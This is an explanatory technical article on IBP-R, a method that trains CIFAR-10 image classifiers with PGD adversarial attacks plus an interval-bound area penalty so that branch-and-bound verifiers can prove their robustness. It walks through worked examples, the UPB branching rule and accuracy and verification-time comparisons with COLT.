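# IBP-R: training neural networks for branch-and-bound verification with adversarial attacks and an interval-bound penalty

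## Why are adversarially trained networks hard to verify?

IBP-R is a method for training image classifiers so that a computer program can prove, image by image, that no small change to the input alters the predicted class. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2022), a workshop paper from the University of Oxford, DeepMind and Google Brain, proposed it as a compromise between two older methods, adversarial training and certified training. Adversarial training produces accurate networks that hold up well against known attacks, but proving their robustness takes too long to be practical. Networks from certified training are quick to verify but less accurate. IBP stands for interval bound propagation, a fast way to compute a range of possible values for every neuron.

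### Bounding the worst case

An adversarial example is an input with an alteration so slight that a person would hardly notice it, yet the network misclassifies the result. To say anything precise about such inputs, researchers first fix which alterations count. The usual choice lets every pixel value move by at most ε, the perturbation radius, independently of the others. For an image x this gives the perturbation region

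C(x) = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i }.

On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual radii are 2/255 and 8/255. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so these radii are two and eight steps on the 256-level brightness scale.

A classifier outputs one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest. It is robust at x if the logit of the correct class stays on top throughout C(x). Training works with a loss L, a number that grows as the network favours wrong classes, so what matters is the worst-case loss

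L_worst(x, t) = max over x′ in C(x) of L(f(x′), t),

where f is the network and t the correct label. Ideally, robust training would pick the weights that make this maximum small on average over the data.

The maximum is hard to compute exactly. Most image classifiers contain thousands of ReLUs, units that pass a positive input through unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Deciding whether such a network is robust on a region is NP-complete, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on every network, and training would need an answer for every image on every pass through the data. Both kinds of training therefore approximate the maximum, one by underestimating it and the other by overestimating it.

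An attack gives only a lower bound on L_worst, the maximum loss in the region. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a random point in the region, steps in the direction that raises the loss, clips the result back into the region and repeats. PGD doesn't show how close the loss at its final point is to the maximum. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten eight on which PGD, with 200 iterations and ten random restarts, found no perturbation that fooled a seemingly robust network. Exhaustive search over the same region found one that the network classified as a two.

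A relaxation replaces the network's true set of possible outputs with a larger, simpler set that contains it, and takes the worst case over the larger set. This gives an upper bound on L_worst that may be far too high, but if the correct class still scores highest in this worst case, the network is robust at that input.

Empirical robust accuracy, the share of test images that stay correctly classified under the attacks tried, is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Verified accuracy, the share for which a verifier completes a proof, is a lower bound. An image does not count as verified if the verifier runs out of time, so a network may be robust on most images and still have a verified accuracy near zero.

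### One small network, three bounds

To prove robustness, a verifier looks at the margin between the correct logit and a rival logit and asks whether its minimum over the region is positive. Suppose a tiny network computes its margin as

y = 0.25 + a − b, with a = ReLU(2x), b = ReLU(x) and x in [−1, 1].

The property to prove is y > 0, and it holds. For negative x, both ReLUs output zero and the margin y is 0.25. For positive x, y is 0.25 + 2x − x, which increases with x. The minimum is therefore 0.25. PGD could test any number of points without finding a lower value, but this would not prove that none exists.

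**Interval bound propagation.** IBP carries a lower and an upper bound for each neuron through the network, one layer at a time. For a linear layer with weight matrix W and bias vector c, it takes the centre μ and the half-width r of the incoming intervals and computes

μ′ = Wμ + c and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is W with every entry made positive. The new bounds are μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. For a ReLU, it applies the ReLU to the lower bound and to the upper bound. That is the whole method, and Gowal and colleagues put its cost at about two ordinary passes through the network.

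In the example, 2x lies in [−2, 2] and x in [−1, 1], so a lies in [0, 2] and b in [0, 1]. The output layer has centre 0.25 + 1 − 0.5 = 0.75 and half-width 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so IBP gives a lower bound of −0.75, which is too low to verify the network. The output could only reach −0.75 if a = 0 and b = 1, but b = 1 requires x = 1, where a = 2. The bound is loose because IBP ignores that a and b depend on the same x.

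**The Planet relaxation.** A tighter bound keeps some of that dependence. If a ReLU's input bounds l and u lie on both sides of zero, the ReLU may be on or off within the region; it is ambiguous, or unstable. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, confined the output of such a ReLU by three linear inequalities:

output ≥ 0, output ≥ input, output ≤ u (input − l) / (u − l).

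Together they describe a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the ReLU between l and u. The Planet relaxation is named after Ehlers's verification tool. The triangle's area is −l·u/2, and IBP-R's penalty shrinks this area. A stable ReLU, whose input bounds share a sign, needs no triangle because its graph between those bounds is a straight line, so the relaxation is exact.

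With every ReLU in this form, finding the lowest possible y is a linear program, which solvers handle well. In the example, the triangle for b allows values up to (x + 1)/2, while a must be at least 0 and at least 2x. The minimum is at x = 0, where the relaxation allows a = 0 and b = 0.5, giving y = −0.25, although b = 0 there in the real network. This bound is 0.5 higher than IBP's but still too low.

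Branch-and-bound verification splits the problem into cases. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) showed that several earlier verifiers were versions of this procedure. The verifier picks an ambiguous ReLU and creates two subproblems, one with the ReLU off (input at most zero, output zero) and one with it on (input at least zero, output equal to input). It then computes a lower bound on the margin for each. If the bound is positive, that case contains no counterexample and the verifier discards it. Otherwise, the verifier splits the case again. Meanwhile, it searches for an actual input with a negative margin, which would prove the property false.

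Splitting b settles the example:

- With b off, x is at most 0 and b = 0. Since a ≥ 0, y is at least 0.25.
- With b on, x is at least 0 and b = x. Since a ≥ 2x, y is at least 0.25 + x, whose minimum is again 0.25.

Both cases are positive, which completes the proof.

Splitting a instead would not have improved the bound by itself. If the verifier keeps the old triangle for b, the point x = 0 with b = 0.5 remains feasible in both cases, so the bound stays at −0.25. To benefit from the split, the verifier would have to recompute b's input bounds, which takes extra computation. In a network with thousands of ReLUs, the choice of which one to split matters a great deal.

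### What adversarial training leaves behind

With k ambiguous ReLUs there may be as many as 2ᵏ cases. Good bounds let a verifier discard most of them early, but the worst case is exponential in k, so the number of ambiguous ReLUs matters more than the size of the network. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) write in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* that a network with 1,000 ReLUs, of which 100 need splitting, is probably much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that all need splitting.

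Adversarial training does little directly to reduce the number of unstable ReLUs, those whose inputs can be either positive or negative within the region being verified. It uses PGD to perturb each training image, then updates the weights using the perturbed image. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) justifies this with Danskin's theorem, which says that, for continuously differentiable functions, the gradient at the worst point also gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. But the loss depends only on the network's output at that one point, so it doesn't directly push the inputs of hidden ReLUs away from zero across the rest of the region or tighten the relaxation.

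Xiao and colleagues measured this difficulty on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at a radius of 0.1. Their adversarially trained network classified 99.17% of unmodified test images correctly, but an exact verifier given an hour per image could prove robustness for only 19 of the 100 images they tried. That figure is out of date, since the network was small and the verifier dates from 2018, but newer tools have not removed the problem. In *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of training methods, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) trained a larger network with PGD on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255. Its standard accuracy (on unmodified images) was 88.67% and its empirical robust accuracy was 72.41%. They put its verified accuracy at about zero, because a modern branch-and-bound verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images in 1,000 seconds each. Ten images is a small sample, but the result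 was the same for every adversarially trained network in the benchmark. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) writes that verifiers still fail on such networks in reasonable time, despite sustained progress in the algorithms.

The CTBENCH experiments on MNIST suggest that adversarial training makes networks easier to verify than standard training does, since it left far fewer ReLUs switching on and off around each image. Certified training left fewer still, about a third as many as adversarial training in one comparison. These counts come from sampling 50 noisy copies of each image, so they miss some switches. A verifier relies on computed bounds, so it treats more ReLUs as ambiguous than really are. Plain interval arithmetic overstated the number of ambiguous ReLUs in the third layer of Xiao and colleagues' MNIST networks by 128.5%. Loose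 bounds add cases to split and make each case harder to discard.

### What IBP training gives up

Certified training starts from the other approximation. In the IBP training of Gowal and colleagues, three of whom later worked on IBP-R, the computer propagates the whole perturbation region through the network as intervals. It then assembles the most pessimistic set of logits that the intervals allow, with the correct class at its lower bound and every other class at its upper bound. Writing z for the ordinary logits, ẑ(ε) for the pessimistic ones and ℓ for the usual cross-entropy loss, the training loss is

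κ ℓ(z, t) + (1 − κ) ℓ(ẑ(ε), t).

The weight κ falls from 1, which gives ordinary training, to ½ while the radius grows from zero to its target. Gowal and colleagues found this gradual schedule necessary for stable training.

IBP bounds are usually too loose to be useful on networks that weren't trained with them. The 2018 work showed, surprisingly, that training on these bounds changes the network so that they become fairly tight. A proof then takes little more computation than running the classifier. Training with tighter relaxations has mostly given worse results, because their losses are less smooth and harder to optimise. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes IBP as the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training.

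But IBP training also lowers standard accuracy, by about 21 points relative to PGD training in the CTBENCH comparison at 2/255. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, explain why by studying when IBP is exact. They analyze networks without ReLUs, where the algebra is manageable, and measure tightness, the width of the smallest possible output box divided by the width of the box IBP computes. In the small example above, removing the ReLUs leaves y = 0.25 + 2x − x. The true half-width of y is 1 and IBP's is 3, so the tightness is one third. IBP's box is too wide because the two paths from x to y have opposite signs and partly cancel, but IBP adds their sizes.

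For a two-layer linear network, IBP is exact only if all paths between any given input and output agree in sign. If the two layers together map d inputs to d outputs and no entry of the combined matrix is zero, only 2d − 1 of its d² signs can be chosen freely, or 19 out of 100 for d = 10. Training for tight IBP bounds therefore prevents much of the offsetting between features that a network could otherwise use, which lowers accuracy. The proof covers linear networks, but experiments in the same paper showed the pattern in ReLU networks too, with IBP training greatly increasing tightness and training without IBP barely changing it.

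### Room for a middle route

By 2021, IBP was clearly not the only verifier available, which weakened the case for accepting the drawbacks of high tightness. Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021), in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, describe a contest in which twelve teams ran their tools on standard formats and hardware. De Palma and colleagues concluded from it that exact verifiers now scaled significantly better. Much of the gain came from replacing general-purpose solvers with bounding methods that run many subproblems at once on graphics processors. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, still combined such bounding with branch-and-bound, though they add that neural network verification "remains an open problem".

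De Palma and colleagues observe that networks trained directly on an upper bound typically gain little from a more accurate verifier than the one used in training. Adversarially trained networks could gain much more, but they have too many ambiguous ReLUs for branch-and-bound to work through. The networks that can benefit are in between, with some ambiguous ReLUs kept for accuracy but few enough for branch-and-bound to handle.

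Xiao and colleagues had already tried this in 2018 by adding a penalty on ambiguous ReLUs to adversarial training. On MNIST, one network trained with the penalty had 16% as many ambiguous ReLUs as its counterpart trained without it. Verification ran 65 times faster, and standard accuracy fell by one percentage point. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the penalty raised verified accuracy from 7.09% to 20.27% but lowered standard accuracy from 50.69% to 40.45%. A later method, COLT (convex layer-wise adversarial training), did much better at small radii, but it trains the network in stages, freezing more layers and changing the settings at each stage. De Palma and colleagues wanted to get COLT's results from a single training run, using no bounds that require more computation than IBP.

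## How does IBP-R train a network?

IBP-R trains all the weights together on one loss, which is adversarial training plus a penalty on ambiguous ReLUs. For a training image x with label t, De Palma and colleagues define the loss as

κ [ max over x′ in C₊(x) of L(f(x′), t) + (ρ/2) Σ max(−l, 0) · max(u, 0) ] + (1 − κ) L(f(x), t) + λ ‖θ‖₁

and minimise its average over the training set. Here θ stands for the network's weights, and l and u are the lower and upper bounds on a neuron's input. The sum runs over every neuron in the network. The coefficients ρ and λ stay fixed, while κ rises from 0 to 1 during training. (In IBP training κ multiplied the ordinary loss, so its role here is reversed.)

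### Attacks on an enlarged region

The maximum in the loss is over C₊(x), the region in which each pixel value may change by up to αε. Here ε is the radius used later for verification, and α is between 1.6 and 2.1 in the experiments. Training approximates the maximum with the loss at the point that an eight-step PGD attack reaches.

Attacking a larger region than the verifier will examine may look wasteful. The reason for it is that verification is easier when the network is robust by a wide margin. Take the network from the previous section,

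y = 0.25 + ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x), with x in [−1, 1].

The Planet relaxation's bound on y is −0.25, which is 0.5 too low, so the verifier had to split a ReLU. If the constant were 0.6 instead of 0.25, the bound would still be 0.5 too low, but it would be 0.1 and the proof would need no splitting. A network that withstands attacks at 2.1 times the target radius will usually have spare margin at the target radius. This isn't guaranteed, because PGD can miss the worst point in the large region, as it can in the small one.

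The clean loss L(f(x), t), computed on the unmodified image, contributes to training only while κ is below 1. Once κ reaches 1, the network trains on attacked images alone. IBP training, by contrast, keeps half of the weight on clean images to the end.

The last term is the ℓ1 term, the sum of the absolute values of all weights, which drives many of them towards zero. In earlier work, Xiao and colleagues added this term to adversarial training on MNIST. The share of images that their exact verifier could prove robust rose from 19% to 82.17%, even though the verifier had two minutes per image instead of an hour. The average solving time fell from 2,970 seconds to 22. They argue that zero weights help by removing variables from the verifier's equations. Small weights also narrow the IBP intervals.

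### The area penalty

The penalty in IBP-R is the total area, computed from IBP bounds, of the triangles that the Planet relaxation puts in place of ambiguous ReLUs throughout the network. Unlike the IBP loss, which is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, the penalty doesn't involve the correct label and doesn't bound any loss. An IBP-R network may therefore suit a branch-and-bound verifier even if its output intervals are far too wide for a proof by IBP alone.

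The area is easy to derive. For an ambiguous ReLU, the triangle has its corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The side along the horizontal axis has length −l, and the opposite corner is at height u, so

area = ½ (−l) u.

For a stable ReLU, either max(−l, 0) or max(u, 0) is zero, so the neuron adds nothing to the penalty. The loss multiplies (−l)u by ρ/2, which is the same as multiplying the area by ρ.

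In the example, the input of ReLU(2x) lies in [−2, 2], which gives an area of 2. The input of ReLU(x) lies in [−1, 1], which gives 0.5. De Palma and colleagues also include the output in the sum, although no ReLU follows it. IBP bounds y within [−0.75, 2.25], which adds half of 0.75 × 2.25, or about 0.84.

However, training computes these bounds at the enlarged radius. With α = 2.1, the input ranges over [−2.1, 2.1], and the two hidden areas become 8.82 and 2.205. Their total grows from 2.5 to 11.025, a factor of 2.1² = 4.41. The output's share rises from 0.84 to about 4.12.

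Enlarging the radius also makes the penalty act on some neurons that are already stable at the target radius. Suppose the input of a first-layer ReLU lies between 0.5 and 2.5 at radius ε, so the ReLU is always on. At 2.1ε the interval widens to [−0.6, 3.6], which gives a penalized area of 1.08. Training therefore encourages ReLUs to stay stable over a larger region than the one being verified.

**The gradient.** Write the interval in terms of its centre m and half-width r, so that l = m − r and u = m + r. For an ambiguous ReLU,

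area = ½ (r² − m²),

and the derivatives are −m with respect to the centre and r with respect to the half-width. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so it narrows the interval and moves the centre away from zero, in whichever direction the centre already lies. If m is positive, the lower bound is closer to zero than the upper bound is, and the ReLU is nearer to being always on. The penalty then pushes the centre up, towards that state. If m is negative, it pushes the centre down, towards always off.

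The penalty's derivatives are −u/2 with respect to the lower bound l and −l/2 with respect to the upper bound u. For a ReLU with l = −0.5 and u = 2, they are −1 and 0.25, so the penalty pushes the lower bound up four times as strongly as it pushes the upper bound down. The push on l depends on u, so it doesn't fade as l approaches zero but stops abruptly when l crosses it.

Both hidden ReLUs in the example have m = 0, where the derivative with respect to the centre is zero, so the penalty favours neither state. It can only narrow the intervals, which in this network means shrinking the weights 2 and 1. If ReLU(2x) had a bias of 0.5, its interval at the original radius would be [−1.5, 2.5], and the penalty would increase the bias.

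These pushes are specific to each image, so one image may move a ReLU towards always on while another moves it towards always off. Some of this variation is necessary, because a ReLU that was on for every image would act as a linear unit. Ideally, each ReLU would be on for some images and off for others, without switching inside any one image's region. How close training can get to this without losing accuracy depends on ρ.

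IBP intervals are wider than the ones a good verifier computes, so any ReLU that is ambiguous under a tighter method is also ambiguous under IBP, with at least as large an area. At a given radius, the penalty is therefore an upper bound on the total area that remains in the verifier's relaxation. But it also penalizes ReLUs that a better bound would have shown to be stable, so some of the resulting loss in accuracy may not make verification any easier.

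### Leaving out images that the attack has broken

De Palma and colleagues also tried a variant with masking, which drops an image's penalty but keeps its attack loss when the training attack changes the image's predicted class.

Proving that a network is robust at an image requires tight relaxations, but disproving it takes only one counterexample, which an attack can usually find. The paper therefore argues that if the network is unlikely ever to be robust at some image, tightening the relaxation around that image makes the network less flexible without yielding a proof.

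But the training attack searches the enlarged region, which extends beyond the region the verifier checks. With α = 1.6, an attack may change the class at 1.5 times the target radius even though the image is robust at the target radius. Masking then removes the penalty from an image that a verifier might have proved robust with a tighter relaxation. The mask is only a guess about which images cannot be proved robust, but training recomputes it each time an image comes up, so the penalty returns if a later attack on that image fails.

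### Schedule and settings

Starting with attacks and the penalty at full strength would make optimisation hard, so IBP-R phases both in. During a mixing phase, κ rises linearly from 0 to 1 and the training radius from 0 to αε. The penalty is phased in more slowly than either, because κ multiplies it and the areas also grow with the radius. Halfway through mixing, the penalty for a first-layer neuron centred at zero with fixed weights is an eighth of its final value. When α is 2.1, the training radius passes the target radius ε just before the halfway point.

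De Palma and colleagues used these settings on CIFAR-10:

| Setting | Radius 2/255 | Radius 8/255, no masking | Radius 8/255, masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Radius in training | 4.2/255 | 13.6/255 | 12.8/255 |
| ρ/2 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| λ | 0.00002 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Images per batch | 100 | 150 | 150 |

The settings are the same with and without masking at 2/255, but at 8/255 the masked variant uses twice the penalty coefficient, perhaps because fewer images contribute to the penalty.

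Without masking, the penalty coefficient is 50 times larger at a radius of 8/255 than at 2/255. The wider training region also makes the area of a zero-centred first-layer ReLU about ten times larger if its weights stay the same, so together the two changes increase that ReLU's penalty by a factor of more than 500. The networks used at the two radii differ in size, so this factor does not measure exactly how strongly the penalty affects either one, but the penalty is evidently light at 2/255. Even there, a small coefficient can matter because the penalty sums over 49,402 hidden ReLUs.

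The paper gives the length of training as 800 "training steps", 600 of them for mixing. A step here almost certainly means an epoch, a full pass through the training set, rather than the usual single weight update on one batch. If each step were one batch of 100, training would cover CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images only 1.6 times, and the reported training time of 9,340 seconds at 2/255 would mean nearly 12 seconds per batch. The learning rate, which starts at 0.01 and is multiplied by 0.95 at each epoch after mixing ends, would have less than one epoch left in which to shrink. The numbers are plausible if steps are epochs. Each epoch then has 500 updates of roughly 23 milliseconds each, and the learning rate falls more than 28,000-fold over the last 200 epochs.

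IBP-R uses COLT's attack settings unchanged, with eight PGD steps and a step size of 0.25. The step size is presumably a fraction of the radius, since an absolute change of 0.25 would overshoot the region many times over. De Palma and colleagues tuned the other settings, including α and ρ, on the evaluation set, as they note earlier work commonly did. The reported accuracies are therefore probably a little too high, since they were measured on the same images used for tuning.

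### What came from Xiao and colleagues

The general recipe of adversarial training plus an ℓ1 term plus a penalty on unstable ReLUs is the 2018 method of Xiao and colleagues. Their penalty has a different shape. They began with the function sign(u) · sign(l), which is 1 for a stable ReLU and −1 for an unstable one. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so training can't use it, and they replaced it with a smooth approximation that they minimise:

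−tanh(1 + u·l).

(De Palma and colleagues print this term as tanh(1 − l·u), which has the same S-shape but is steepest at a different value of u·l.)

The tanh function levels off at −1 and 1, so a badly unstable ReLU adds hardly more to the penalty than a moderately unstable one, and the total depends mostly on how many ReLUs are unstable. For the same reason, the gradient nearly disappears where instability is worst. At u·l = −5, the slope with respect to the product is about 0.1% of its maximum. The area penalty does not level off, and its gradient is largest for the widest intervals, which loosen the relaxation most. However, the tanh penalty keeps pushing a little after a ReLU becomes stable, while the area penalty stops at that point, so its safety margin comes from the enlarged radius.

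Xiao and colleagues ran their attacks at the target radius. For smaller networks, they also used an improved form of interval arithmetic that cancels terms where it can. Suppose two ReLUs receive z + 2 and −z + 2, with z between 0 and 1, and the next layer adds their outputs. Plain interval arithmetic puts the sum between 3 and 5. Since both ReLUs are always on, the improved version can add the expressions first, which cancels z and leaves exactly 4. In the third layer of their MNIST networks, this brought the overestimate of unstable ReLUs below 36.8%, less than a third of what plain intervals gave. But it took more memory and training time, and for larger networks they used plain intervals, as IBP-R does throughout.

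They also pruned the trained network, which IBP-R does not do. They set weights below 0.001 to zero and removed ReLUs that were on, or off, for fewer than 10% of training images.

### What came from COLT, and what IBP-R left out

The area penalty and most of the form of the loss come from COLT. In *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses*, Balunovic and Vechev describe COLT as a procedure with a verifier and an adversary in every iteration. The verifier tries to prove robustness with a convex relaxation, and the adversary looks for points inside the relaxation that make the proof fail. No real input could produce some of these points, so ordinary adversarial training never encounters them. They can still block the proof, so COLT trains the network to classify them correctly too.

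COLT trains a network in stages, starting with attacks on the input image, much like ordinary adversarial training. It then freezes the first layer, replaces that layer's possible outputs with a convex set that contains them, and trains the remaining layers against attacks inside this set. It then freezes another layer and repeats the process, so a five-layer network takes four stages. At the start of every stage, κ gradually shifts the weight from the previous stage's attack loss to the new one.

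The convex sets are zonotopes. *Improving the Certified Robustness of Neural Networks via Consistency Regularization* (2020), which adopts the same layer-wise training, describes a zonotope as the set of all points a + Ae, where a is the centre, A is a matrix and every entry of e lies between −1 and 1. Neurons share the entries of e, so a zonotope can record that two neurons depend on the same input. In the small example, the inputs of the two ReLUs are 2e and e. Without the ReLUs, their difference is e, so the zonotope gives the exact half-width, which IBP overestimates.

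The zonotope relaxation of an ambiguous ReLU is a parallelogram. Its upper edge is the upper edge of the Planet triangle, and its lower edge is parallel to the upper one and passes through the origin. Its area is (−l)u, twice the triangle's. COLT penalises this area in only one layer per stage, and because the earlier layers are frozen, the penalty changes only that layer's weights.

IBP-R is close to COLT's first stage with the penalty applied to every layer and a larger α. De Palma and colleagues kept that stage's attacks on the input and dropped all the later stages. They trained at up to 2.1 times the target radius, compared with 1.05 to 1.512 times for COLT. IBP-R needs one value of α and one of ρ for the whole run, while COLT can have a different penalty coefficient, training radius and learning rate for every stage.

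IBP-R also needs less computation than COLT to get its bounds. Computing zonotope bounds exactly takes a lot of computation, so COLT estimates them with random projections. IBP needs only a few evaluations of the network for all its bounds. De Palma and colleagues point out that relaxations based on linear bounds need a number of evaluations that grows with the number of input values, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values.

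IBP-R doesn't train against points that exist only in the relaxation. It relies on the penalty to keep the relaxation small, so that there are fewer such points. *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (2020) offers some support for this choice. It presents AdvIBP, which combines an attack loss with a loss computed from a relaxation. AdvIBP gave competitive verified error with attacks on the input alone, although attacks on hidden layers helped further. The same experiments showed that strong attacks inside a hidden layer's relaxation are easy to find when the relaxation is loose, and that training against them doesn't by itself tighten the relaxation. The parallel with IBP-R is only partial, because AdvIBP still had its relaxation-based loss to tighten the relaxation.

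## How are IBP-R networks verified, and what did the first experiments find?

De Palma and colleagues verified IBP-R networks with an adapted version of OVAL, a branch-and-bound framework that had done well on large COLT-trained networks in the 2021 verification competition. The verifier has 1,800 seconds for each image and stops early if it seems unlikely to finish in time based on its recent progress.

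The verifier searches for counterexamples with MI-FGSM, an attack similar to PGD but with momentum, so each step also depends on the gradients from earlier steps. It runs this attack repeatedly with different settings. The experiments below use the same attacks to measure empirical robust accuracy.

### Bounds from straight lines

The lower bounds on the margin come from methods based on CROWN, which is much faster than solving a linear program. CROWN encloses each ambiguous ReLU between two straight lines and substitutes these lines backwards from the output to the input. The result is a linear function of the image, whose minimum over the region is easy to compute. The upper line is the top edge of the Planet triangle. The lower line passes through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1. (This α is unrelated to the factor by which IBP-R enlarges the training region.)

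Take the small network from the earlier sections, y = 0.25 + ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x), with x in [−1, 1]. ReLU(2x) raises the margin, so a lower bound on y uses its lower line, 2αx. ReLU(x) reduces the margin, so the bound uses its upper line, (x + 1)/2. Together they give

y ≥ 0.25 + 2αx − (x + 1)/2 = −0.25 + (2α − 0.5)x.

The minimum over the region is −0.25 − |2α − 0.5|, so the bound is −1.75 with α = 1 and −0.25 with α = 0.25. The second bound equals the linear program's. α-CROWN, from *Fast and Complete* (2020), searches for good slopes by gradient ascent.

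Splitting causes a new problem. In the case where ReLU(2x) is on, the verifier can replace it with exactly 2x, but plain CROWN has no way to use the condition that x is at least 0. Its bound becomes −0.25 + 1.5x, which falls to −1.75 at x = −1, a point that doesn't belong to this case at all. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this by giving each split a multiplier β ≥ 0. Since 2x ≥ 0 in this case, subtracting β · 2x keeps the bound valid:

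y ≥ −0.25 + (1.5 − 2β)x.

Setting β = 0.75 cancels x and brings the bound back to −0.25. Any β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop optimising at any point and the proof remains sound. Wang and colleagues reported verification up to three orders of magnitude faster than branch-and-bound with linear-programming solvers.

De Palma and colleagues use β-CROWN to bound the margin. They compute the bounds l and u on the inputs of hidden ReLUs with five steps of α-CROWN, only once, before any splitting. A split in an early layer could tighten the bounds in every later layer, but updating them all may take thousands of computations per subproblem. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021), an earlier paper by four of the five IBP-R researchers, found that accepting looser bounds and examining more subproblems worked better.

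### Choosing the ReLU to split

Ideally, the verifier would try every possible split, compute bounds for both resulting cases and keep the best split. That would take far too long with tens of thousands of ReLUs, so practical rules estimate each split's benefit instead.

Bunel and colleagues' rule, SR, scores all ReLUs in one backward pass through the network. Its estimates are often unreliable because they rely on a looser relaxation than β-CROWN's. FSB, from the 2021 paper, uses similar scores only to shortlist up to two ReLUs per layer. It then computes quick bounds for both cases of each candidate and chooses the ReLU whose worse case has the highest bound. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes FSB as a special case of lookahead branching, which simulates splits before choosing one. Simulating splits improves the choice but adds computation at every split.

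De Palma and colleagues proposed a cheaper rule, Upper Planet Bias (UPB), which reuses the values of α and β from the bounding step. For an ambiguous ReLU it computes

score = [(−l) · u / (u − l)] · max(λ, 0)

and the verifier splits the ReLU with the highest score. The fraction is the height at which the triangle's top edge crosses the vertical axis, which is also the largest gap between that edge and the true ReLU. The multiplier λ measures how strongly the ReLU's output counts against the margin in the current bound. If λ is negative, the bound uses the lower line, which adds no constant error, and the score is zero. One backward pass gives λ for every ReLU.

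In the small network, ReLU(x) has a height of 0.5 and λ = 1, so its score is 0.5. ReLU(2x) has a height of 1 but λ = −1, so its score is 0, even though its triangle has four times the area. UPB therefore chooses ReLU(x), the split that raises the bound from −0.25 to 0.25 and completes the proof.

The gain of 0.5 equals the score because the score is the constant that the top edge subtracts from the bound, and splitting the ReLU removes this constant. In general, the gain and the score can differ because a split also changes the slope of the line, and the rest of the network may not be able to compensate. In this example, changing the slope α for ReLU(2x) to 0.5 when ReLU(x) is on and to 0 when it is off compensates for the change.

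UPB's formula has the same form as a backup score that SR already used when its main scores were too low. UPB's contribution is to take λ from the optimised β-CROWN bound. This can make a difference only in networks with more than one layer of ReLUs, where λ for an early layer depends on the slopes chosen in later layers. With a single layer, λ is the output weight with its sign reversed either way.

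The exact form of the first factor seems to matter little. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) reused this verification setup but replaced the height with (−l) · u, which is twice the triangle's area. On an MNIST network, both versions verified 98.43% of the test images.

### The branching test

De Palma and colleagues compared the three rules by running the verifier on the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images, leaving out those the network misclassified. They used one IBP-R network per radius and trained the 8/255 network with the masking variant.

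| Radius | Rule | Mean time (s) | Mean subproblems | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | UPB | 113.42 | 931 | 5.70% |
| 2/255 | FSB | 127.65 | 1,244 | 6.22% |
| 2/255 | SR | 215.89 | 5,185 | 11.66% |
| 8/255 | UPB | 237.24 | 936 | 12.55% |
| 8/255 | FSB | 243.29 | 795 | 12.92% |
| 8/255 | SR | 303.76 | 6,745 | 15.13% |

The subproblem counts cover only the images on which neither UPB nor FSB timed out. At 8/255, UPB needed more subproblems than FSB but finished sooner on average, because it spends less time choosing each split.

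UPB's advantage over SR is clear, but its lead over FSB is small. At 2/255, UPB timed out on 22 of 386 images, FSB on 24 and SR on 45. UPB took about 5,500 fewer seconds in total than FSB, and FSB's two extra timeouts could account for up to 3,600 of those. At 8/255, the total saving was about 1,640 seconds, less than the time limit for one image.

The margins were smaller still on two COLT-trained networks. At 2/255, UPB averaged 99 seconds and FSB averaged 104. At 8/255, UPB averaged 100 seconds and FSB averaged 101, but FSB had slightly fewer timeouts. UPB is therefore best seen as a simpler replacement for FSB that performs about as well.

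Even with UPB, verification takes far longer than training. An IBP-R network classifies roughly 7,800 test images correctly at 2/255, and verifying them at 113 seconds per image would take about ten days on one GPU. Training the network took just over two and a half hours, though on a different GPU model.

### Accuracy and training time

For the main experiment, De Palma and colleagues trained IBP-R and COLT networks on CIFAR-10 and evaluated them on all 10,000 test images. They repeated each training run three times. The networks were small, with about 2.1 million parameters and either five layers (for 2/255) or four (for 8/255). The table gives mean accuracies in per cent, with standard deviations across the runs.

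| Radius | Method | Standard | Empirical robust | Verified | Training time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | COLT | 78.37 ± 0.24 | 65.66 ± 0.13 | 61.88 ± 0.11 | 30,500 |
| 2/255 | IBP-R | 78.19 ± 0.52 | 66.39 ± 0.12 | 61.97 ± 0.18 | 9,340 |
| 2/255 | IBP-R, masking | 78.22 ± 0.26 | 66.28 ± 0.17 | 61.69 ± 0.29 | 9,630 |
| 8/255 | COLT | 51.94 ± 0.14 | 31.68 ± 0.23 | 28.73 ± 0.23 | 10,300 |
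| 8/255 | IBP-R | 51.43 ± 0.21 | 31.89 ± 0.11 | 27.87 ± 0.01 | 5,920 |
| 8/255 | IBP-R, masking | 52.74 ± 0.30 | 32.78 ± 0.33 | 27.55 ± 0.22 | 5,890 |

At radius 2/255, IBP-R and COLT tie on verified accuracy. The difference of 0.09 points amounts to nine test images and is smaller than either method's standard deviation. IBP-R's main advantage is that it trained in less than a third of the time.

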